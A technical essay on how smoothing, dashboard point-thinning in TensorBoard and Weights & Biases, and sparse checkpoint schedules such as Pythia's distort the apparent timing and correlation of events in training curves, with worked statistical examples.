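A kernel measured in checkpoints has no fixed width in steps, because the main analysis combines evenly spaced checkpoints with logarithmically spaced ones. The paper's formula for the 2,203 checkpoints gives an average spacing of about 26 steps around step 3,000, so 20 checkpoints cover about 530 steps there, about 1,050 around step 9,200 and about 1,900 at the end of the 150,000-step run. The kernel is also slightly lopsided in steps. At step 3,000, 20 checkpoints on each side reach about 490 steps back and 560 forward.

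The critical times for the models trained on 24, 32 and 46 rules are 3,030, 3,180 and 3,300 steps. The gaps between them, 150 and 120 steps, are each less than a third of the kernel's standard deviation. Smoothing could still preserve their order if the three loss curves have similar shapes around the minimum, but we can't tell from the smoothed curves whether they do.

The smoothing can't have produced the general increase in critical time that Carroll and colleagues remark on. The critical time rises from 1,360 steps with 6 rules to 14,700 with 128, and between 46 and 64 rules it rises by 5,900 steps, more than five times the local kernel width.

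They also report that turning points in the second component coincide with the minima of the loss on new rules. Both curves were smoothed with the same kernel, so smoothing does not delay one relative to the other, but it could easily hide an offset of a few hundred steps. They warn that principal components of a purely random path also have smooth turning points, and they treat the ones they found as meaningful because these agree with the loss. How closely the two line up is therefore better checked on the raw curves.

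### Waves from random numbers

Smoothing can produce turning points in a curve that contains only noise. In 1927, the Soviet statistician Eugen Slutsky applied a moving average to random numbers from a public lottery. According to the Minneapolis Fed's *The Meaning of Slutsky*, the results formed waves that looked just like business cycles. An English version of his paper appeared ten years later as *The Summation of Random Causes as the Source of Cyclic Processes* (Slutzky, 1937). Economists now call the appearance of waves in averaged random data the Slutsky–Yule effect, after Slutsky and the British statistician Udny Yule.

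The waves arise because neighbouring averages share most of their readings. If a few high readings fall close together, they raise every average whose window includes them, and the plot shows a hill. For pure noise under a Gaussian kernel, peaks are on average about 5.1 bandwidths apart. With h = 500, a 50,000-step run of noise would contain about 20 peaks, roughly one every 2,600 steps. A peak would then usually fall within 1,000 steps of B's jump at step 8,300, even though the peaks are only smoothed noise.

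Pollock, an econometrician at the University of Leicester, disputes the common claim that filters create such fluctuations, arguing that the filters economists now normally use can't do so. The word "create" needs care because a linear filter only strengthens or weakens waves that the data already contain. Random noise contains waves of every length, so removing the fast ones makes the slow ones visible. This distinction matters little to a reader of a training plot, because the slow waves still don't correspond to any event in the network.

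Yule's best-known contribution, from 1926, concerned a related problem, "nonsense-correlations" between unrelated series that change over time. *On spurious regressions with trending variables* (2016) recalculates the correlation in his example as 0.95. Yule also warned against explaining such results after the fact, since it is possible, "given a little ingenuity and goodwill, to rationalize very nearly anything" (quoted in *Revisiting Simpson's Paradox*, 2016).

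Yule's example involved series with trends, which can correlate strongly without any smoothing. Training curves often have trends too. A loss that falls throughout a run will correlate strongly with a test score that rises throughout it, even if the two are unrelated. Smoothing adds a second source of correlation, which remains even if both curves are flat apart from noise.

### How many independent readings remain

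Smoothing makes individual correlations between unrelated curves, positive or negative, much larger in magnitude, because the smoothed curves contain fewer independent values than plotted points. The average correlation over many pairs remains zero.

For two unrelated series of N points, the variance of the sample correlation r is approximately

Var(r) ≈ (1/N) Σ ρ_X(k) ρ_Y(k)

where ρ_X(k) and ρ_Y(k) are the correlations of each series with itself k points later, and the sum runs over all positive and negative k. If the points are independent, only the term for k = 0 remains and the variance is 1/N. The effective sample size is the number of independent points that would give the same variance as the smoothed series.

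An EMA of independent noise keeps a fraction β of its last value and adds fresh noise, so its correlation with itself k points later is β^|k|. The sum becomes

1 + 2(β² + β⁴ + β⁶ + …) = (1 + β²)/(1 − β²)

and the effective sample size is

N_eff = N(1 − β²)/(1 + β²)

*Effective degrees of freedom of the Pearson's correlation coefficient under autocorrelation* (Afyouni, Smith and Nichols, 2019) traces this correction to a 1935 paper by Bartlett. The table below applies the correction to 500 points. The last column shows how often two unrelated curves would pass an ordinary 5% significance test that treats all 500 points as independent.

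| β | Effective sample size | Typical size of a chance correlation | Unrelated pairs that look significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| no smoothing | 500 | 0.04 | 5% |
| 0.9 | about 52 | 0.14 | about 53% |
| 0.95 | about 26 | 0.20 | about 66% |
| 0.99 | about 5 | 0.45 | about 84% |

At β = 0.99, a correlation of 0.5 between two smoothed curves is therefore very weak evidence of a relationship. More frequent logging or a longer run may not help as much as expected. After this smoothing, the 5,000 readings in the example run are worth only about 50 independent ones. The false-positive rate of the uncorrected test stays the same as N grows, because the effective sample size is a fixed fraction of N.

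Cliff, Novelli and colleagues (2020) confirmed this in simulations in *Assessing the Significance of Directed and Multivariate Measures of Linear Dependence*. They generated pairs of independent series with 512 points, filtered them and tested whether they were related. With a nominal error rate of 5%, ordinary tests gave more than 15% false positives, and longer series did not fix the problem. Filtering also increased false positives in tests of Granger causality, which check whether the past of one series helps to predict another and which researchers might use to show that an internal measure leads a behaviour. For these tests, the excess shrank as the series became longer.

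Afyouni and colleagues correlated the activity of one brain region in one person with that of 114 regions in a different person. Only about 6 of these correlations should look significant by chance, but an ordinary test found 40. After they corrected for autocorrelation, 3 were left.

The simple formula assumes that the raw readings are independent noise around a constant level, that the two series are unrelated at every lag, that both use the same β, and that N is large compared with the memory of the EMA. The last assumption is doubtful for 500 points at β = 0.99, which span only five time constants, so "about 5" is a rough figure. Training data may violate the others, because curves have trends and successive checkpoints share most of their history. Two scores from the same test examples also share noise, which produces a real correlation of no scientific interest.

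The more general sum also covers other kinds of smoothing, such as a Gaussian kernel. If the kernel's standard deviation is h points, the effective sample size for smoothed noise is about N/(2.5h). Independent noise at all 2,203 of Carroll and colleagues' checkpoints would then be equivalent to about 44 independent readings after smoothing. If a plot doesn't give the smoothing setting, *Assessing Time Series Correlation Significance* (2024) shows how to estimate the effective sample size from the roughness of the two curves.

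Smoothing only one of two unrelated curves does not inflate their correlation if the other consists of independent readings, because every term in the sum except k = 0 is then zero. The advice for correlations therefore differs from the advice for dates, where smoothing a single curve can create a false gap.

### When smoothing is justified

Smoothing can also reveal a relationship that noise conceals. Suppose two curves contain the same slow component, and each has independent noise with twice that component's standard deviation. Their raw correlation is only 0.2. An EMA with β = 0.95 removes about 97% of the noise variance, and if the shared component changes slowly enough to survive, the correlation rises to about 0.9. The smoothed correlation describes the relationship between the underlying curves better than the raw one does. It is also well above 0.2, the typical chance correlation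 between two 500-point series of independent noise smoothed this way, although Yule's warning still applies if the shared component is only a steady drift.

For a claim about timing, the bandwidth should be well below the gap between the events. With h = 50, a sixth of the 300 steps between A and B, smoothing moves B's 10% point by only about 60 steps. If the noise in A has a standard deviation of 0.5, the smoothed bump is about eight times as high as the remaining noise. With h = 500 it is about ten times as high, so a tenfold increase in bandwidth improves this ratio very little but reverses the apparent order of A and B.

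The analyst should also calculate the uncertainty in an event's date from the unsmoothed data. Neighbouring smoothed values agree closely because they share readings, so their scatter makes the date look far more certain than it is. The analyst can instead estimate the noise from the raw readings, including any autocorrelation, and then repeat the smoothing and dating on many simulated copies of the curve with fresh noise. The spread of the simulated dates shows how precise the original date was.

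*Implicit learning of predictable sound sequences modulates human brain responses* describes a simpler precaution. The researchers found unexpectedly early brain responses in data smoothed on both sides, so they repeated the whole analysis without the smoothing filter to check whether it had produced them.

Widmann and Schröger similarly accept filtering because it can reveal signals that researchers would otherwise miss, but they give priority to more trials and cleaner recordings. The equivalent for checkpoint measurements is to test each saved model on more examples, which reduces noise without mixing readings from different steps.

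## What TensorBoard and Weights & Biases do to a curve before it is drawn

Most people view a training log in a dashboard, a program that reads the log, drops some of the points, smooths the rest and draws the result. Two common dashboards are TensorBoard, the free viewer from Google's TensorFlow project, and Weights & Biases (W&B). Both have a smoothing slider that runs from 0 to 1. The lag that smoothing adds, measured in steps, depends on the slider setting, the logging interval, how many points the dashboard kept and, in W&B's default mode, how much of the run the chart shows.

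### One slider and two logging intervals

TensorBoard's slider sets β in an ordinary EMA with the start correction. A Chinese blog post, *TensorBoard标量图中的平滑曲线是如何做的平滑?* ("How does TensorBoard smooth the curves in its scalar charts?"), reproduces the code, which takes the readings in order and ignores their step numbers. W&B also offers a plain EMA, and its *What formula do you use for your smoothing algorithm?* confirms that the formula matches TensorBoard's. In *Tensorboard smoothing is biased to initial values*, alexirpan (2017) complained that the first readings had too much influence, so old TensorBoard screenshots may differ at the left edge.

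The loop runs once per logged point, so the lag in steps depends on the logging interval. At β = 0.9, the mean lag is 9 steps for a training loss logged every step and 900 steps for a test score logged every 100 steps. If both quantities jump at step 8,300, the smoothed loss passes the midpoint of its jump at step 8,306 and the smoothed test score does so at step 8,900. A reader would naturally conclude that the test score took about 600 steps to respond.

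### TensorBoard's random sample

TensorBoard also thins long curves. By default, it keeps up to 1,000 readings per series, according to the source code in TensorFlow's *scalars plugin* (2017) and the help text in TensorFlow's *core plugin* (2017). It uses reservoir sampling, which works on a log of any length. TensorBoard keeps the first 1,000 readings, and then each new reading has a chance of permanently replacing a random older one. This chance shrinks as the log grows, so all readings are about equally likely to survive. The newest reading always stays at the end of the list, according to the code in TensorFlow (2015).

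The smoothing then runs on the remaining points, so thinning changes the lag. ivanstepanovftw (2024), in *Discretization and smoothing*, reported that the EMA gives different results for series that TensorBoard has thinned differently. The example run has 5,000 readings, 10 steps apart. After TensorBoard cuts them to 1,000, they are 50 steps apart on average, and the mean lag at β = 0.99 rises from 990 steps to 4,950.

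The lag therefore grows during the run. At step 10,000 the log holds about 1,000 readings and TensorBoard keeps practically all of them. Smoothed A peaks at step 8,290 and smoothed B reaches half its height at step 8,980, as in the earlier calculation. By step 50,000, the same slider setting puts A's peak near step 8,400 and B's half height near step 11,300. The apparent gap has grown from 690 steps to about 2,900, while the true gap is still 300. Points already drawn move because the EMA is computed on a changing sample of the log, whereas an EMA of the full log would leave them in place.

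A comment in the Stack Overflow thread *tensorboard doesnt show all data points* describes the same effect in reverse. After raising the limit to 3,000 values, the user had to increase the smoothing setting from 0.99 to 0.999 to get a similar-looking graph. Tripling the number of points should require an increase only to 0.99^(1/3), or about 0.997, but the change is in the expected direction.

The user who started the thread was training a reinforcement-learning system for 20 million steps, with a reading every 10,000, and saw two peaks in the game score between steps 4 million and 6 million. By the next morning, at about step 12 million, both had disappeared. Zooming in did not bring them back, and they were missing from the exported file too. The timing is consistent with reservoir sampling, because the log grew from about 600 readings at step 6 million to about 1,200 at step 12 million.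 But the default limit would have dropped only one reading in six by then, so the chance of losing two separate one-reading peaks was about 1 in 36. The user may have been unlucky, or that version of TensorBoard may have kept fewer points than people in the thread suggested.

In the example run, a spike that lasts for a single reading has a 1 in 5 chance of being kept. Comparisons between curves depend on whether the curves lose the same readings. TensorBoard's older Python loader gives each series its own random-number generator but starts them all from the same seed, so two metrics with readings at the same steps keep the same positions. A spike that they share therefore appears in both charts or in neither. TensorBoard uses a faster loader where one is available, and that loader may choose its points differently.

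### W&B's default: memory as a share of the chart

W&B's default method is a time-weighted EMA, which takes the distance between readings into account. W&B publishes sample code for it. If s is the slider setting, x_i and y_i are the step and value of reading i, R is the range of the chart's x-axis, and V is a constant that the code calls VIEWPORT_SCALE, the code computes:

w = min(√s, 0.999)

a_i = w^(V(x_i − x_{i−1})/R)

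L_i = a_i L_{i−1} + y_i

D_i = a_i D_{i−1} + 1

smoothed y_i = L_i / D_i

The first line turns the slider setting into a weight w and caps it, so all settings above 0.998 give the same result. The second measures the distance between the last reading and the new one in viewport units of R/V steps each, and calculates how much of the past to keep over that distance. L is a running sum of the readings that gives older ones less weight, and D is the sum of those weights. Both start at zero, and dividing L by D gives a proper average from the first reading onwards, so the method needs no separate start correction. *Variable and Fixed Interval Exponential Smoothing* (Movellan, 2015) defines smoothing for unevenly spaced readings in the same form.

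The time constant is −1/ln w viewport units. A setting of 0.9 gives about 19 units and a setting of 0.99 gives about 199. In steps, this is

τ = (R/V) × (−1/ln w)

The logging interval does not appear in this formula, so the training loss and the test score from the earlier example would have the same time constant, and their mean lags would differ by about 50 steps instead of 891. W&B's default is the better method for curves with different but regular logging intervals.

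It handles a change of interval within one curve less well, because every reading adds 1 to D, whether it represents 10 steps of training or 1,000. Suppose the time constant is 950 steps, and a curve goes from a reading every 10 steps to one every 1,000 just as its value jumps from 0 to 1. The many old readings outweigh the first new one, which makes up only 3% of the smoothed value. The smoothed curve passes one half on the fourth new reading, 4,000 steps after the jump. With a reading every 10 steps throughout, the delay would have been about 650 steps. Researchers often save checkpoints densely at first and sparsely later, so curves of checkpoint measurements are especially prone to this error.

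The range R causes a different problem. If a viewer zooms in on a tenth of the run, R shrinks to a tenth and so does the time constant, whatever the value of V. The published sample doesn't give that value, so take V = 1,000 purely as an illustration. With the slider at 0.9 and all readings included, the example run then gives these dates:

| Visible range | Time constant | Peak of A | Half height of B | Apparent gap |
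|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 steps | 949 steps | 8,280 | 8,950 | 670 |
| 5,000 steps | 95 steps | 8,080 | 8,360 | 280 |

Zooming in has moved both events and cut the gap between them by more than half. The range also grows as training continues or when someone adds a longer run to the same chart. Two screenshots of the same run at the same slider setting can therefore show different timings.

Weights & Biases has also changed its default smoothing method. An older help page listed the plain EMA as the default, so "smoothing 0.9" in a caption may refer to either method. To reproduce such a plot, a reader needs to know the method, the visible range and the number of points as well as the smoothing value.

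### Spikes in buckets and random samples

W&B thins curves in one of two ways. Weights & Biases' *Point aggregation* describes the default, "full fidelity", which divides the x-axis into buckets and draws the line through the last value in each. The number of buckets depends on the chart's size and how many runs it shows. W&B says this mode preserves extreme values, but it uses each bucket's minimum and maximum only for optional shading around the line, which is off by default.

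Suppose the chart of the example run has 500 buckets, each covering 100 steps and holding ten readings. One bucket runs from step 8,000 to step 8,090. If an otherwise flat curve has a one-reading spike at step 8,040, the line doesn't show it, because it plots only the bucket's last value, which is back at the baseline. A spike would appear only if it fell on the bucket's final reading.

A slightly longer spike appears in the wrong place. Suppose the curve jumps to 1 at step 8,020 and then falls by 0.1 with each reading. By step 8,090 it is down to 0.3, the value W&B draws for that bucket. By the end of the next bucket the curve is flat again. If the chart puts each value at its own step, the spike appears 70 steps late and at less than a third of its height. Zooming in helps because W&B recalculates the buckets for the visible range and, once the range is short enough, draws every point.

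The alternative mode draws a random sample, and W&B's documentation is inconsistent about its size. *Point aggregation* gives 1,500 points, while *What happens when I log millions of steps to W&B?* says that the service cuts any line of more than 1,000 points down to 1,000. Neither document has a date, so they may describe different versions. The second also says that the sample changes whenever the viewer reloads the page.

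Weights & Biases' *Sampling and Bucketing*, an older help page, says that W&B samples each metric separately, so spikes that occur at the same step may not appear together in the plot. Suppose the loss and another metric have readings at the same steps, and both spike for one reading at step 8,040. If W&B samples 1,500 of 5,000 points from each metric, each spike has a 30% chance of appearing. Both appear in 9% of page loads, only one in 42%, and neither in 49%. With 1,000 points, both appear in only 4%.

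Reloading the page a few times is a useful test in this mode, because a spike that appears on some reloads but not others must be very short. But a viewer who stops reloading once the two spikes line up has selected the picture that supports the claim.

### Smoothing after thinning

In most cases, W&B applies its plain EMA to the full history before bucketing, which it says is usually more accurate. It smooths after bucketing when it samples or groups runs, plots an expression calculated from several metrics, or uses an x-axis that shows time or doesn't always increase. Grouping is the most important exception because papers often show the average of several runs.

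The next table gives the mean lag on a steady slope for the example run at β = 0.99, with each dashboard setting applied to the same 5,000 readings. The lags are smaller early in the run.

| Points that enter the EMA | Average spacing in steps | Mean lag in steps |
|---|---|---|
| all 5,000 readings | 10 | 990 |
| W&B, random sample of 1,500 | 33 | 3,300 |
| TensorBoard, reservoir of 1,000 | 50 | 4,950 |
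| W&B, grouped runs in full fidelity, up to 500 points | 100 | 9,900 |
| W&B, grouped runs in 250 averaged buckets | 200 | 19,800 |

If a researcher views a run alone and then as part of a group, the lag can grow twentyfold with no change to the slider. The default time-weighted method avoids most of this increase because its time constant doesn't depend on how many points remain.

### Thinning methods that keep the extremes

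Dashboards could choose their points more carefully. *Data Point Selection for Line Chart Visualization* (2023), from a group at Ghent University, compares four methods that keep original readings instead of averages:

- EveryNth keeps one reading out of every n and ignores the values.
- MinMax keeps the lowest and highest reading in each bucket.
- M4 keeps the first, last, lowest and highest.
- Largest-Triangle-Three-Buckets (LTTB) keeps one reading per bucket. It picks the one that forms the largest triangle with the point it chose in the previous bucket and the average of the next bucket.

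MinMax, M4 and LTTB would all keep the one-reading spike at step 8,040 at its true step and full height. EveryNth would catch it one time in ten. LTTB keeps only one reading per bucket, so if a bucket contained both an upward and a downward spike, it would lose one of them. MinMax and M4 would keep both, but they need more points per bucket. With a budget of 1,000 points, the example run would have 1,000 buckets of 50 steps under LTTB, 500 of 100 steps under MinMax and 250 of 200 steps under M4.

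M4 can reproduce the image of the full data pixel for pixel, so the Ghent group judged the methods by how closely the thinned line resembled a drawing of all the data, and by how much it changed when a viewer zoomed or moved the chart slightly. The group tested them in three plotting toolkits on a fixed canvas of 800 by 250 pixels. An earlier comparison by Gil and colleagues had found LTTB and M4 only slightly worse than the best available choice, but it left out MinMax and used a single error measure. These tests measure visual likeness, but on a canvas 800 pixels wide, one column of pixels covers about 62 steps of the example run, so even a perfect image can't show when an event happened more precisely than that.

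The order of smoothing and thinning matters for these methods too. In the bucket with the spike, the average of all ten readings is 0.1, but the average of the two readings that MinMax keeps is 0.5. Smoothing after MinMax would therefore make the spike look five times as large as it should. An analyst who wants both should smooth the full log first and thin the result only for drawing.

### How to get the full record

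It is safer to base claims about timing on the log than on the dashboard. TensorBoard's download link is not enough, because the scalars plugin takes the downloaded values from the same reservoir as the chart. The event files on disk still hold every reading. TensorBoard's readme, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms' *tensorboard* page, recommends `summary_iterator` for reading them, and the documentation of tbparse, a Python library, includes a short working example.

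Users can raise the limit without retraining by restarting TensorBoard with, for example, `--samples_per_plugin scalars=100000`. Setting the limit to 0 should keep every point, but one user in the Stack Overflow thread found that it made all the points disappear and used a very large number instead. In W&B, `run.scan_history(keys=["Loss"])` returns the complete history of the `Loss` metric.

An export recovers only the points that the training program logged. W&B advises users to log fewer than 10,000 points per metric to keep charts fast. In a run of a million steps, that is at most about one point every 100 steps.

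## How gaps between checkpoints hide or create coincidences

The full log can restore points that a dashboard dropped, but it can't restore the weights between two checkpoints, which were never saved. If a curve is at 0 at the step-8,000 checkpoint and at 1 from step 9,000 on, we know only that it changed somewhere in those 1,000 steps. Statisticians call the time of such a change interval-censored. Their usual example is a patient who tests negative at one clinic visit and positive at the next, and so was infected at some unknown time between the two.

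Such a change can therefore be dated only to an interval between two steps. If one change lies between steps a₁ and b₁ and another between a₂ and b₂, the second came between a₂ − b₁ and b₂ − a₁ steps after the first. For two changes in the same interval of length h, that range runs from −h to h, so the order is unknown. For changes in neighbouring intervals of that length, the order is certain, but the gap could be anywhere from almost 0 to 2h steps.

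Peaks and dips are harder to date than lasting changes. On a curve with one smooth peak, the true maximum can lie anywhere between the checkpoints just before and just after the highest one, a range of 2h, where h is the checkpoint spacing.

### How often two changes share an interval

Suppose the checkpoints are h steps apart and their position has nothing to do with the events. The first of two lasting changes is then equally likely to fall anywhere in its interval. The second, d steps later, falls in the same interval unless the first came in the last d steps of it. For d smaller than h,

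P(same interval) = 1 − d/h

If two events happen 300 steps apart and checkpoints are saved every 1,000 steps, there is a 70% chance that both fall between the same two checkpoints and first show up together, assuming the first event is equally likely to happen at any point between checkpoints. The chance is 40% with a checkpoint every 500 steps and 94% with one every 5,000.

In the other 30% of cases at h = 1,000, a checkpoint falls between the two changes and they appear one interval apart. The apparent gap is therefore either 0 or 1,000 steps. Its average over many randomly placed grids equals the true gap of 300 steps, but no single run can show a gap of 300.

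Recording only one of the curves more often may not show which change came first. If the first change is visible in a loss logged every 10 steps and the second only at checkpoints, the order is still uncertain unless a checkpoint falls between the two changes. The chance of that is d/h, or 30% here.

Many researchers save checkpoints at a constant ratio instead of a constant distance, for example at doubling steps. Each interval then has the same length, ln r, on a logarithmic scale, where r is the ratio between successive checkpoints. The same argument gives, for changes at steps t₁ and t₂ with t₂/t₁ below r,

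P(same interval) = 1 − ln(t₂/t₁)/ln r

If checkpoints are saved at doubling step counts, changes at steps 8,000 and 8,300 have a 95% probability of falling between the same two checkpoints. Changes at steps 300 and 600 are also 300 steps apart, but a doubling schedule always separates them. The chance of separation depends on the distance between the changes as a proportion of the training so far.

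### The example run on five schedules

These probabilities are averages over all possible positions of the checkpoint grid, but a real run has only one grid position. If checkpoint steps double from step 1, one checkpoint falls at step 8,192, which happens to be between the peak of A and the jump in B. The next table shows what a researcher would see in the example run if both curves were available only at checkpoints. It lists the peak of A at the checkpoint where A is highest, and the jump in B at the first checkpoint where B is at its new level.

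| Checkpoints | Highest reading of A | B first seen at | Apparent gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| every 100 steps | 100% at 8,000 | 8,300 | 300 |
| every 1,000, including 8,000 and 9,000 | 100% at 8,000 | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| every 1,000, including 7,400 and 8,400 | 14% at 8,400 | 8,400 | 0 |
| every 1,000, including 7,500 and 8,500 | 4% at both | 8,500 | A is missed |
| doubling: 4,096, 8,192, 16,384 | 63% at 8,192 | 16,384 | 8,192 |

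The doubling schedule makes a 300-step gap look like 8,192 steps, about 27 times its true length. A reader might look for a slow process that takes thousands of steps to carry the effect from A to B.

With checkpoints at steps 7,500 and 8,500, both readings of A are at 4% of its full height, which any realistic noise would hide. B then appears to change while A stays flat, and a researcher could dismiss a real connection. When checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, only 47% of possible grid positions include a checkpoint where A is above half its height, and in 14% of positions every checkpoint shows less than a tenth of it. Later checkpoints still show the change in B because B stays at its new level, so accounts of training based on sparse checkpoints will tend to include lasting changes and omit temporary ones.

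The apparent order of A and B can also reverse. Some analysts date a jump to the middle of its interval, which is sensible because the first checkpoint after the jump is half an interval late on average. In the third row of the table, midpoint dating puts B at step 7,900, 500 steps before the apparent peak of A. This reversal occurs in 20% of positions of a 1,000-step grid, and in all of them A appears at less than a third of its height.

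Plotting programs also join the points with straight lines. In the second row, the line for B leaves zero at step 8,000, exactly where A peaks, and climbs until step 9,000. On the doubling schedule, it leaves zero at step 8,192, again at the apparent peak of A, and climbs for 8,192 steps. A reader who dates B by the start of this line will conclude that it coincides exactly with A's peak, while one who dates it by the first high reading will see a long delay. Drawing the checkpoints as separate dots avoids both impressions.

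### Coincidences between unrelated curves

A coarse grid also makes unrelated events coincide. Suppose a run has 20 equal intervals and each of six unrelated curves has one event, equally likely to fall in any of them. The chance that all six fall in different intervals is

(20 × 19 × 18 × 17 × 16 × 15)/20⁶ = 0.44

so there is a 56% chance that at least two events share an interval. This is the birthday problem, in which surprisingly few people are enough to make a shared birthday likely. Any given pair has only a 5% chance of matching, but six curves make 15 pairs. With ten curves the chance of at least one match is 93%.

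If the reader also accepts neighbouring intervals as "about the same time", the chance of at least one match among six curves rises to 94%. Six unrelated curves would produce a match more often than not, so a match is much better evidence when the researcher named the pair of curves before looking than when they found the match first and explained it afterwards.

The calculation assumes that events spread evenly over the run, which they seldom do. Let p_i be the probability that an event falls in interval i. Two unrelated events then share an interval with probability

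Σ p_i²

This sum is smallest when all intervals are equally likely, and any clustering raises it. Suppose each event has an 80% chance of falling in the first five of the 20 intervals, spread evenly across those five. The chance that one pair of events shares an interval rises from 5% to 13%, and the chance of at least one match among six curves rises from 56% to 90%.

Events often cluster early in training because the loss falls fastest then and many abilities start from nothing. Two events can therefore fall in the same early interval just because both tend to happen while the network is changing quickly, so their shared timing is weak evidence that one caused the other.

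### Smoothing over checkpoints that double

An EMA over checkpoint measurements lags by a number of checkpoints, so if each checkpoint comes at twice the step number of the last, the lag multiplies the step number at which a feature appears by a constant factor. At β = 0.6 the mean lag is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 checkpoints. On a curve that changes by the same amount at each checkpoint, the smoothed value equals the raw value from 1.5 checkpoints earlier. That lag is a factor of 2^1.5, or about 2.8, in step number, so a feature at step 1,000 appears at about step 2,800, and one at step 10,000 appears at about step 28,000.

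The general factor is r^(β/(1−β)), which grows quickly with β. At β = 0.8 the mean lag is 4 points, so with doubling checkpoints the factor is 16. People often smooth a training loss with β = 0.99, which on the example run's 10-step log delays a steady trend by 990 steps wherever it occurs. With β = 0.6 and doubling checkpoints, the lag is longer for changes that come later in training, and for a change at step 10,000 it is about 18,000 steps.

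Smoothing also widens the gap between two such features by the same factor. At β = 0.6, features that belong at steps 1,000 and 2,000 appear about 2,800 steps apart instead of 1,000.

A sudden jump again behaves differently from a steady trend. The smoothed curve reaches 40% of the jump's height at the first checkpoint after it and 64% at the second. If each checkpoint came at twice the step of the last, B's smoothed curve would pass half the jump's height at step 32,768, although B jumped at step 8,300. The gap between checkpoints delays the jump's first appearance to step 16,384, and smoothing delays the halfway point by one more checkpoint.

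When a checkpoint schedule changes from doubling to even spacing, smoothing across checkpoints delays early events by a much larger proportion than late ones. The Pythia schedule, described next, doubles up to step 512 and saves every 1,000 steps from step 1,000 on. With smoothing at β = 0.6, the value a steady trend reaches at step 100 appears at about step 280, while the value it reaches at step 20,000 appears at step 21,500.

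### What Pythia's checkpoints can resolve

EleutherAI's Pythia suite is a widely used public record of language-model training. According to the *Pythia-70M* model card, each model in the suite has 154 checkpoints: one at step 0, ten at steps that double from 1 to 512, and one every 1,000 steps from 1,000 to 143,000. Each step uses 2,097,152 tokens, so 1,000 steps cover about 2.1 billion tokens.

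Pythia's checkpoint spacing was a large improvement on some earlier suites. *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025) notes that an older set of models offered checkpoints only every 20,000 steps early in training, so researchers could not study the first 1,000 steps. But relative to how long the model has been training, the gaps between Pythia's checkpoints are widest up to step 2,000. The next table uses the logarithmic formula to give the chance that an interval containing one change also contains a second change at a 20% higher step number.

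| Pythia checkpoints | Ratio | Chance that both changes fall between them |
|---|---|---|
| 256 and 512 | 2.00 | 74% |
| 512 and 1,000 | 1.95 | 73% |
| 1,000 and 2,000 | 2.00 | 74% |
| 2,000 and 3,000 | 1.50 | 55% |
| 3,000 and 4,000 | 1.33 | 37% |
| 4,000 and 5,000 | 1.25 | 18% |
| 8,000 and 9,000 | 1.13 | 0% |

After step 5,000, checkpoints are close enough together to distinguish any two changes whose step numbers differ by 20%. Near the end of the run, the step numbers of successive checkpoints differ by less than 1%, which is finer spacing than most studies need.

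Chance matches from step 512 to the end are therefore much more likely than one would expect with 143 intervals. If unrelated events are equally likely to fall anywhere on a logarithmic scale over that range, two of them share an interval with probability 4.5%, about the same as with 22 equally likely intervals.

A different schedule could have given better early resolution with the same storage. Its 154 checkpoints could cover every step up to about step 15, with each later checkpoint at a step number 7% higher than the one before. Checkpoints would then be about 140 steps apart around step 2,000, but about 7,000 steps apart around step 100,000. The released schedule is finer from roughly step 14,000 onwards. Its even spacing is better for studying late training, and nobody knew in advance what people would use the models to study.

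Researchers often widen the gaps further by measuring only some of the released checkpoints, because each measurement takes computation. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) uses 19 of the 154 checkpoints for Pythia-1.4B, spaced roughly equally on a logarithmic scale. Two changes at steps 8,300 and 11,900 would both fall between its checkpoints at 8,000 and 12,000, although the released files include 9,000, 10,000 and 11,000. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) selects 29 log-spaced steps and takes the nearest available checkpoint to each. Before step 2,000, however, no selection can space checkpoints more closely than a factor of about 2, because there are no files in between.

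The method of analysis can reduce time resolution further. *The Ignition Index* (2026) measures Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B at 19 nearly doubling checkpoints, then searches each series for abrupt changes that divide it into segments of at least three checkpoints. If the algorithm places a change just before step 1,000, the segment after it must include steps 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000, so the next change can't come until after step 4,000. The last segment must include steps 32,000, 64,000 and 143,000, so the algorithm can't detect a separate change in the last 78% of training. The paper reports no significant change for Pythia-1.4B. The model's index did spike at step 8, but a spike at a single checkpoint can't form its own segment.

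Some results depend little on checkpoint spacing. *Mode Dynamics* (2026) breaks a model's movement during training into a few main patterns, or modes. Refining the spacing from 1,000 steps to 100 raised the effective number of modes only from 2.0 to 3.0, and the five leading modes still closely reproduced the combined contribution of all modes, though their directions shifted. But the effective number of modes summarises a whole trajectory, so it can hold up at a spacing too coarse to date a single event.

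*Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (2026) avoids the coarse part of the schedule by using every checkpoint from step 7,000 to step 129,000, where successive checkpoints are at most 14% apart. An analysis over this range can compare late events well, but it misses the early transitions, which end before step 7,000.

### A dip at step 2,000 or step 2,850

*Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) now provides a much finer record of one early transition. In the task it studies, the model reads an unfinished sentence that mentions one person once and another twice, and should complete it with the name mentioned once. For example, after "Mary and John went shopping, and John handed a drink to", the next word should be "Mary". An answer counts as right if the model prefers the correct name to the repeated one, so guessing gives 50%. Early in training,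 the accuracy of Pythia models falls below that, to 31.7% in the 160M model, 29.3% in the 410M model and 36.3% in the 1B model, before it recovers and eventually comes close to 100%.

Among the released checkpoints, the lowest point is at step 2,000 for the two smaller models and at step 1,000 for the 1B model. If each curve has a single smooth dip, its true minimum lies between the neighbouring checkpoints, which are steps 1,000 and 3,000 for the smaller models and steps 512 and 2,000 for the 1B model. The two smaller models could therefore have reached their minimums almost 2,000 steps apart, even though both have their lowest checkpoint at step 2,000. The 1B model may have reached its minimum before the others, but the ranges overlap from step 1,000 to step 2,000, so these checkpoints don't prove it.

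Dahiya and Blondin trained another 160M model and saved it much more often. In their model card, *Pythia-160M Retrained (seed 42), dense checkpoints* (2026), they say they did this because of the spacing between the released checkpoints. The new run has a checkpoint every 50 steps from step 100 to step 3,000, and its lowest accuracy is at step 2,850.

Checkpoint spacing alone probably doesn't explain why accuracy was lowest at step 2,850 in the new run and at step 2,000 in the released one. If the new run had been saved on the released schedule, its lowest accuracy would most likely have appeared at step 3,000, which is only 150 steps from 2,850, and not at step 2,000, which is 850 steps away. The two runs may really have dipped at different times.

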